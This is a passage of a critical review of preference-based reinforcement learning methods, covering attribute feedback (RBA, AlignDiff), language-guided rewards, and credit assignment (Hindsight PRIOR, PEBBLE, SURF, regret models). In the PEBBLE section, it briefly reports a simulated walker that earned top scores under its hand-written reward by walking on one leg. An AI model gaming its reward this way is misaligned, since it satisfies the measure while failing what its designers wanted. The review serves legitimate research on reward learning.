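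The test also favours RBA in a way the table doesn't show. Every target was a setting of the named attributes, so the simulated user never wanted anything the builder had not foreseen. A real user who dislikes the robot's stoop could not correct it with sliders for softness and step size, and would have to go back to comparing clips. When the named attributes do cover what the user wants, RBA's advantage over comparisons is too large to dismiss.

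Guan and colleagues also tried identifying each attribute to the network by a sentence embedding of its name (numbers that represent the phrase's meaning) instead of by its position in a list. RBA-Global did about as well as before, except for a lower success rate on the stricter Snake test. The researchers did not test whether this let a user ask for something "gentler" when the builder had labelled "softness", and they listed better use of the phrases' meaning as future work.

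### Who pays for the ten judgements?

The paper's main claim is that users can get the behaviour they want by giving feedback "just around ten times", less than a tenth of what comparisons require. This is a fair account of the user's effort, and it even understates the saving for RBA-Global, but it leaves out the labelling needed to build the system. To learn two attributes together, RBA-Global needed around 200 labelled clips, and RBA-Local needed around 200 pairs.

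Suppose labelling a clip takes as much effort as a user's judgement. RBA-Global saves each user about 158 judgements in Lane-Change and about 81 in Walker, so the total saving makes up for the builder's work by the second user in Lane-Change and the third in Walker.

The units differ, however. RBA-Global needs the 200 clips ranked on each attribute, and in the experiment a program could rank them from its measurements. A person sorting them by pairwise comparison would need roughly 1,250 comparisons for one attribute and 2,500 for two. On that count, the method saves effort overall only from about the 16th user in Lane-Change and the 31st in Walker. These figures are pessimistic, since a rougher ordering may well be enough.

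A company that sells household robots would easily have thirty-one users, but for someone training one agent for their own use, comparisons could take less work. In a 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Guan and colleagues said that learning from feedback was still far from affordable for small businesses and individuals, and that they next aimed to reduce the builder's annotation work.

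### Where it got stuck

Both versions failed more often when the target lay near an extreme, such as a very soft or very reckless walk. In one Walker trial, RBA-Global raised the target score for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the robot's steps did not get longer. The user kept asking for longer steps, but the binary search had almost no range left and the trial made no progress. RBA-Local sometimes returned the original clip unchanged, for instance when the user asked for more softness while the robot was taking very long steps.

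Guan and colleagues checked which of RBA-Global's two networks caused its problems. The strength scores followed the measured attributes well, even at the extremes. The reward network was weaker because it has to learn a different ordering of the clips for every possible target, while the scores need only one ordering per attribute.

Real users could make mistakes that binary search can't recover from, because it never returns to a range it has ruled out. If the user in the earlier example says "harder" by mistake at 8, the program searches between 0 and 8 and can't reach 11. The experiment avoided this problem by using simulated teachers, which don't make such mistakes. A product would need some way to undo an answer.

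The researchers also tried to learn attributes without the builder's labels. They trained a network to compress each clip into a few numbers, hoping that one of them would correspond to something like sharpness of steering. The network grouped clips that looked alike, but it missed subtle differences and didn't order the clips in a meaningful way. They concluded that attributes have to come from labels.

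That conclusion now looks a little too strong. In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to place its demonstrations on a single scale, with distances proportional to differences in movement. People only have to label the two ends, for example "gentle" and "firm". At run time, a language model converts a request such as "fold a bit more loosely than before" into a new point on the scale, so the user can specify both the direction and the size of a change. In a cloth-folding task, the robot adjusted its folding step by step in the requested direction, while policies that took the words as direct input soon settled on one tightness.

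The demonstrations in *TacStyle* varied mainly in either the pressure of a wipe or the tightness of a fold, so a scale that captures the main difference between clips will capture the right attribute. Guan and colleagues' clips varied in two or three attributes at once. Robledo and colleagues say that requests like "firmly but slowly" would need further work. They also had a language model write the users' requests, so their result is little evidence of how real people would phrase them.

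### Keeping the scores and dropping the reward

In an appendix, Guan and colleagues mention a simpler design in which a policy takes the target scores directly as input, without first learning a reward. They decided against it because a reward is more general and because earlier results suggested that learning the reward first is more robust. Several later systems use the simpler design.

In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) build on RBA but criticise it for making the agent adapt its policy whenever a user changes their mind, and for basing the reward on single states although attributes belong to whole movements. The original experiment gives some support to the second criticism, because Guan and colleagues had to combine five consecutive states into one before the network could detect an unstable arm.

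AlignDiff uses a network to score whole clips of behaviour on each attribute from 0 to 1. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then generates several plans for future movement based on the requested scores. The scoring network selects the plan closest to the request, the agent takes its first step, and the process repeats. A new request therefore needs no new training, but generating the plans makes the agent slow to act.

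Unlike the original study, the one by Dong and colleagues used human participants. Crowd workers compared clips on attributes that included "humanness", which nobody could measure with a formula. Afterwards, 424 people sorted videos of the same agent with one attribute set to low, medium and high. They got the order right 85% of the time for AlignDiff and 25% for what Dong and colleagues call an improved version of RBA. Dong and colleagues had reconstructed that version themselves, and it failed completely on the humanoid. The comparison is fairer on Walker, where people got the order right 94% of the time for AlignDiff and 59% for the RBA version.

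Two more of their results bear on the original experiment. AlignDiff averaged 85% when it learned from human labels and 74% when it learned from measurements, which suggests that proxies like foot speed miss part of what people see. In a one-legged hopping task, cutting the labels from 10,000 to 2,000 made almost no difference, but cutting them to 500 made the agent noticeably less accurate, so the builder may need more than 200 clips.

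In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) added attribute-by-attribute comparison, inspired by RBA, to a platform for collecting feedback from crowd workers. They kept an attribute-conditioned reward but also gave the target scores directly to the policy. A simulated walker changed its speed and torso height when they changed the targets mid-run, but they tested only one task.

When a program can measure an attribute, the builder may not need people. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) automatically sorts robot runs into four levels of an attribute such as speed, and trains a policy to produce the requested level. For each of four tasks, the researchers dropped two of the eight available measures because asking for them either changed nothing or conflicted with the task.

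### Letting people name the attributes

In all these systems, somebody fixes the attributes before the user arrives. Work on language-guided rewards tries to remove that restriction.

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* takes a similar approach to RBA-Local. Its program turns both clips and remarks into vectors. When a user says "move farther from the stove", the program adds the remark's vector to the clip's vector to get an imagined better clip, and trains the reward to score it higher than the original. It also trains the reward to score this clip higher than those that other remarks would have produced, on the reasonable assumption that people mention what matters most to them. In tests with a real robot arm, this method's ratings were 23.9% higher on average than those for learning from comparisons, and it took 11.3% less time.

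*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting annotators invent the attributes while they compare clips. One annotator might judge a pair on speed, on hygiene and on how carefully the robot set down a plate. A single network learns from all these judgements. It uses essentially the same formula as RBA-Global uses for strength, but takes a phrase as input instead of an attribute from a fixed list, so what it learns about "fast" can also apply to "speed". The policy then takes the scores as input, as in AlignDiff.

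For a task in which a robot moved toast to a plate, annotators compared 295 pairs of clips and made over 1,477 judgements under 41 labels. Each judgement took about half as long as an ordinary comparison, because annotators made about five each time they watched a pair. Across four tasks on real robots, the method beat the next best by 38 percentage points on average. Torne and colleagues use the toast task to explain why a single overall choice works badly. If one robot picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast, the annotator has no good way to say which clip is better.

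The evidence from simulation is more mixed. In a task of sorting objects into containers, the new method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for learning from single preferences with a matched number of comparisons. The difference is within the margin of error. The clearest gain came from a task where the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg. The original clips showed fast placements only on the left peg and slow ones on the right. The new method learned to place the nut quickly on the right, while learning from single preferences did not achieve this.

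Annotators can add attributes during training, but the finished policy accepts only a fixed set, and someone still has to choose suitable target scores. RBA-Global is also limited to a fixed set of attributes, but it uses binary search to find suitable target scores.

Other systems put the user's words directly into the reward. *Masked IRL* (2025) trains one reward for many preferences and uses a language model to clarify ambiguous instructions. With *FLORA* (2026), the user writes a scoring rubric and a model rates each step of the robot's work against it. The builder then doesn't have to label clips for each new attribute, but relies entirely on the model to interpret a word like "gently" as the user meant it.

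Guan and colleagues hoped to extend RBA beyond movement and suggested that chatbots could have adjustable levels of formality and of abstraction, so that a child and a researcher get different explanations of the same idea. Much of the training that *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys uses written criticism of a model's answers. Some methods keep the whole critique as an input during training, and others reduce it to a single number. An attribute score would give less detail than a critique but more than one overall mark. Chatbot users can already type "simpler, please", so sliders would be most useful to people who need the same level every time.

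## Getting more from each comparison

Some users can only say which of two clips they like better. To save them effort, a program has to learn more from each choice. Mudit Verma of the Yochan lab worked on this in four papers between 2022 and 2024. The main one presents a method called Hindsight PRIOR. It is joint work with Katherine Metcalf of Apple from Verma's internship there, and Kambhampati is not an author.

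### Many rewards fit the same choices

Suppose a robot arm is learning to open a drawer, and the user prefers a three-step clip in which it grips the handle, pulls, and then waits. One reward network gives the steps rewards of 3, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1, 1 and 1. The return is 3 either way, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same choice for both networks, and we can't use the user's label to distinguish them.

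An agent trained on the first network's rewards gains nothing by pulling. Under the second network, waiting earns as much as gripping, so if the network treats all waiting alike, an arm that never touches the drawer does just as well.

Deciding which moments of a clip led to the user's judgement is called credit assignment. The user could settle this case by comparing a clip of gripping with a clip of waiting, but a long task has many such cases, and each would need another question. Programs do assign credit wrongly. *PRIMT* (2025) compared learned rewards with the true ones step by step and found that an earlier method's rewards were noisy or highly variable, even where they captured preferences between whole clips.

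Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe an ambiguity that extra labels can't remove. Predicted choices depend only on the difference between the clips' returns, so adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length, but it can change the best behaviour. An agent that loses 1 point per step will hurry to a goal that ends the task. With 2 added to every reward, the agent earns 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

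### The base algorithm

Verma's methods all build on *PEBBLE*, an algorithm by Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021). PEBBLE improves the basic preference-learning loop in two main ways. First, before asking for any comparisons, the agent explores by itself and earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so the first clips show more than random movement. Second, whenever the reward network changes, the program recalculates the rewards for all the agent's stored experience, so the agent can keep learning from it. PEBBLE also picks pairs of clips where the reward network is unsure which one will be preferred.

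Most of the tests used a simulated teacher, but the researchers also trained some agents themselves. With 200 comparisons of one-second clips, they taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. With another 200, they corrected a two-legged walker that had achieved top scores under its hand-written reward by walking on one leg. So comparisons alone can fix an unnatural gait in under an hour, at least when experts make them.

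*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added a way to use pairs that nobody has judged. If the reward network predicts with at least 99% probability that the user would prefer one clip, SURF treats that prediction as a label. It also trims the clips at random, assuming that a slightly shorter or shifted clip would get the same judgement. With SURF, an agent needed 400 labels to learn to open a window as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE had needed 2,500.

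### How Hindsight PRIOR divides the credit

SURF adds more labels but does not determine how to divide credit within each clip. In *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) address this by assuming that people judge a clip by the few moments that best summarise it, and that a program relies on these same moments to predict what comes next.

1. *World model.* A transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, learns to predict the next state from the states and actions so far. It trains on the agent's own experience and needs no labels.
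2. *Importance.* The program runs each labelled clip through the world model and reads off its attention weights, which show how heavily the final prediction draws on each earlier step. The weights add up to 1.
3. *Redistribution.* The program divides the clip's predicted return R among the steps in proportion to their weights αₜ, which gives each step a target of αₜR.
4. *Extra loss.* The program adds the mean squared difference between the predicted rewards rₜ and their targets to the usual cross-entropy loss:

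   loss = cross-entropy + λ · mean((rₜ − αₜR)²)

The constant λ keeps the two terms on a similar scale. It was 1,000 for the robot-arm tasks and 5 for the walking and running tasks.

For a clip with weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and predicted rewards of 2, 2 and 1, the return is 5, so the targets are 0.5, 3 and 1.5. The differences are 1.5, −1 and −0.5, and the mean of their squares is 3.5 / 3, or about 1.17. Training moves reward away from the first step and towards the second.

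The targets add up to the original return, so redistributing it doesn't favour either clip in a pair. The user's labels still determine which clip should have the higher return.

One weakness of the formula is that it gives every target in a clip the same sign as the clip's return. If a robot arm grips a cup well and then drops it, with rewards of 2 and −2, the return is zero and so is every target. The extra loss then pushes the network to predict zero reward for both the grip and the drop, and training on the labels has to counteract this.

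A reward of zero everywhere would also minimize the extra loss. That may be why the agent learned nothing when Verma and Metcalf made λ so large that the labels hardly counted.

### What the tests found

Verma and Metcalf tested the method on six robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, a standard collection that includes opening doors and pressing buttons, and on three movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. A simulated teacher always preferred the clip with the higher true return. Each result is an average over five runs.

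The comparison included PEBBLE and three extensions of it, SURF, RUNE and MRN. RUNE has the agent explore where the reward is uncertain, and MRN adjusts the reward according to how well the agent's value estimates fit the labels. A score of 1 means doing as well, on average over all of training, as an agent that learns from the true reward, so the score depends on how fast an agent learns as well as on its final performance.

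| Method | MetaWorld | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight PRIOR | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| PEBBLE | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| SURF | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| RUNE | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| MRN | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The paper's headline gains of 20% on MetaWorld and 15% on DeepMind Control match a comparison with the average of the four other methods. Against the best of them, the gains are about 18% and 7%.

The MetaWorld results are more convincing than those from the movement tasks, because Hindsight PRIOR had the highest score on all six MetaWorld tasks. In the movement tasks, it was clearly ahead only on *cheetah-run*, with 0.51 against 0.46 for MRN. SURF did better on *walker-walk*, with 0.66 against 0.60, and PEBBLE was ahead by 0.01 on *quadruped-walk*. The paper's claim that the method matches or exceeds the others on every task is therefore overstated.

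Verma and Metcalf also report reaching 80% success on MetaWorld with as little as half the feedback. Even so, the experiments allowed between 400 and 10,000 labels per robot-arm task. At five seconds each, 10,000 labels would take a person about 14 hours.

People also make mistakes, so the researchers had the simulated teacher give the wrong answer 10%, 20% or 40% of the time. Hindsight PRIOR beat PEBBLE at every error rate, and with 20% of the labels wrong it still beat PEBBLE with none wrong. This result comes from only one task, opening a window.

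The errors were also random, and the kind of error can matter a lot. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PEBBLE's average return on a hammering task fell from 2,478 with 10% of the labels flipped at random to 437 with 30%. When 30% of the labels were wrong in a different pattern, the return was 1,214. People's mistakes probably aren't random, since similar clips are harder to judge.

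### Does the model attend to what people notice?

Part of the improvement could have come from giving each step a target, whatever its value. To check this, Verma and Metcalf divided the return equally among the steps, which would make every target in the example 5/3. The agent then did about as well as with plain PEBBLE, and slightly better in some tasks, so it matters which steps get the credit.

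They also tried giving the reward network knowledge of how the environment works without redistributing reward. This helped a little, but less than Hindsight PRIOR. A stronger baseline already existed. In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) trained a reward network to predict the next state as well as the user's choices. With 50 labels on *quadruped-walk*, their agent reached 83% of the performance of one trained on the true reward, compared with 38% for PEBBLE. One of their two versions failed completely on the robot-arm tasks. Hindsight PRIOR's main comparison did not include this method, so it is unclear how much attention weights add to this method.

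The evidence that the weights pick out sensible moments is mostly anecdotal. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the world model attended to the point where the character jumps off a platform towards a rope. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that the moments the model attends to may not matter to a given person, and that different people may care about different moments.

Hindsight PRIOR divides credit using a world model that has no information about the user's goal, which is a serious limitation. If one user wants a quick take-off and another wants a soft landing, it will divide the credit for the same jump in the same way for both. EXPAND avoids this problem by having trainers mark the important objects themselves, but this takes them time. A quality such as a natural gait is spread over the whole clip, so there may be no particular moments to pick out.

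### Three smaller attempts

An earlier version of the method used symbols, in line with the group's case for a symbolic interface. In *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022), this version needed 40 queries to learn a suitable reward for crossing an 8 × 8 grid from one corner to the opposite one, compared with 96 for PEBBLE. It estimated importance from eight true-or-false facts, such as "at the left edge" or "at the bottom right corner", and the second of these identified the goal. After 40 queries, PEBBLE's main difficulty was that its rewards were positive everywhere, because comparisons between equally long clips can't determine a constant added to every reward. When the researchers forced all rewards to be negative, both methods found the best route, although the symbolic method's rewards were still closer to the true ones.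 The 2024 method doesn't use symbols, so its results don't show whether they help.

*Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2023) describes a method that assumes the user would like any clip they have not been shown. It trains the reward network to treat these clips like the winners of past comparisons and unlike the losers. The assumption is hard to defend, because unseen clips from the same pool as the others would lose about half their comparisons, and early in training most of them show failures. It becomes more plausible later, when new clips tend to be better than the ones the user judged earlier. A second loss, which doesn't need the assumption, trains the network to represent two states as similar if the agent can get from one to the other in few actions. Each loss beat PEBBLE on its own, and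 the two together did better still, so the gains don't all depend on the doubtful assumption. The researchers tested only two tasks. They report almost 100% success at sweeping an object into a hole, against about 75% for SURF, but they took SURF's figure from its own paper instead of running it alongside their method.

Before it has seen any labels, a reward network gives some states higher rewards than others by chance. When few labels are available and many rewards fit them, these chance differences can affect what the agent learns. In *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and Kambhampati (2023) first train the network to give the same reward, such as 0.4, to every state the agent visited while exploring. This requires no extra work from the user. On a 7 × 7 grid, the agent did better than with any of four standard starting points, and its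 results varied less than with all of them except a network of zeros, which performed badly. But they ran each version only three times on that grid, which is very few for a claim about variation between runs. The only other test was on a 15 × 15 grid.

### Do people add up rewards at all?

All these methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher return. Knox and colleagues think people often judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by *regret*, which is how much worse a clip leaves the agent than the best possible play from the same starting point. In a task without chance events:

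regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

Here R is the clip's return, and V is the total reward the agent could still collect from a state by acting perfectly.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and starts six steps from its goal. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip ends four steps from the goal and has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. The second ends eight steps away and has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. Using regret instead of return, the formula gives the first clip a 98% chance, which surely better matches most people's preferences.

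Regret also solves the problem of the added constant. Knox and colleagues proved that a program given unlimited comparisons based on regret can always recover a reward that leads to the right behaviour. They also proved that comparisons based on return don't guarantee this.

To see how people choose, they taught 50 online workers the costs and payoffs of a van-delivery game and collected 1,812 choices between clips. Regret predicted these choices modestly better than return, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. This means the regret formula typically gave the chosen option a probability of about 57%, and the return formula about 54%. With little data, programs using regret learned near-perfect behaviour more often than those using return, but both succeeded with plenty of data.

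Regret has drawbacks too. Calculating it requires working out how well a perfect agent would do under each candidate reward. This takes a lot of computation, so Knox and colleagues used an approximation. Using regret also relies on people recognising good decisions, which they are less likely to do in tasks they don't know well.

As *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains, regret is the sum of the actions' advantages with the sign reversed, so if people do judge by regret, a program that adds up rewards risks learning advantages and treating them as rewards. Hindsight PRIOR would then assign credit to the wrong steps. A perfect clip has no regret at any step, and in a flawed clip the regret comes from the mistakes, whether or not they help predict the ending. Verma and Metcalf's experiments can't test this objection, because their simulated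 teacher chose by return.

Chance events create a similar problem. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which is unrelated to Hindsight PRIOR despite the similar name, gives the example of a choice between a gamble that sometimes leads to a good state and a safe action that is better on average. If the labelled clips contain many lucky gambles, the usual formula credits the gamble as well as the good state that followed. Hindsight PRIOR could make this worse if its world model attended to the gamble. Hindsight Preference Learning instead learns rewards that depend on what happened next, then averages them over the possible futures.

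### Later work on credit

Researchers have since tried other ways to divide the credit. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives more weight to steps that resemble an expert's demonstration. This bases each step's importance on the task, which a world model can't do, but someone has to provide the demonstrations. *PAWS* (2026) traces the problem to a mismatch between how programs train a reward and how they later use it. Its method learns from segments of behaviour to reduce that mismatch.

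*PAWS* names Hindsight PRIOR as an earlier method for credit assignment, but other researchers have often compared their work with older algorithms. *SENIOR* (2025) compares its method with five others, including PEBBLE, MRN and RUNE but not Hindsight PRIOR. *Residual Reward Models* builds on PEBBLE, SURF and MRN. Most of the evidence for Hindsight PRIOR therefore still comes from Verma and Metcalf's own experiments.

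The same question arises with language models. Knox and colleagues point out that in the best-known uses of RLHF for language models, each "clip" is a single step. The whole answer counts as one action, so a preference for it doesn't show which sentence made it better. For agents that work over many turns, Lu, Lin and colleagues propose in *HISR* (2026) to reward segments of the work separately.
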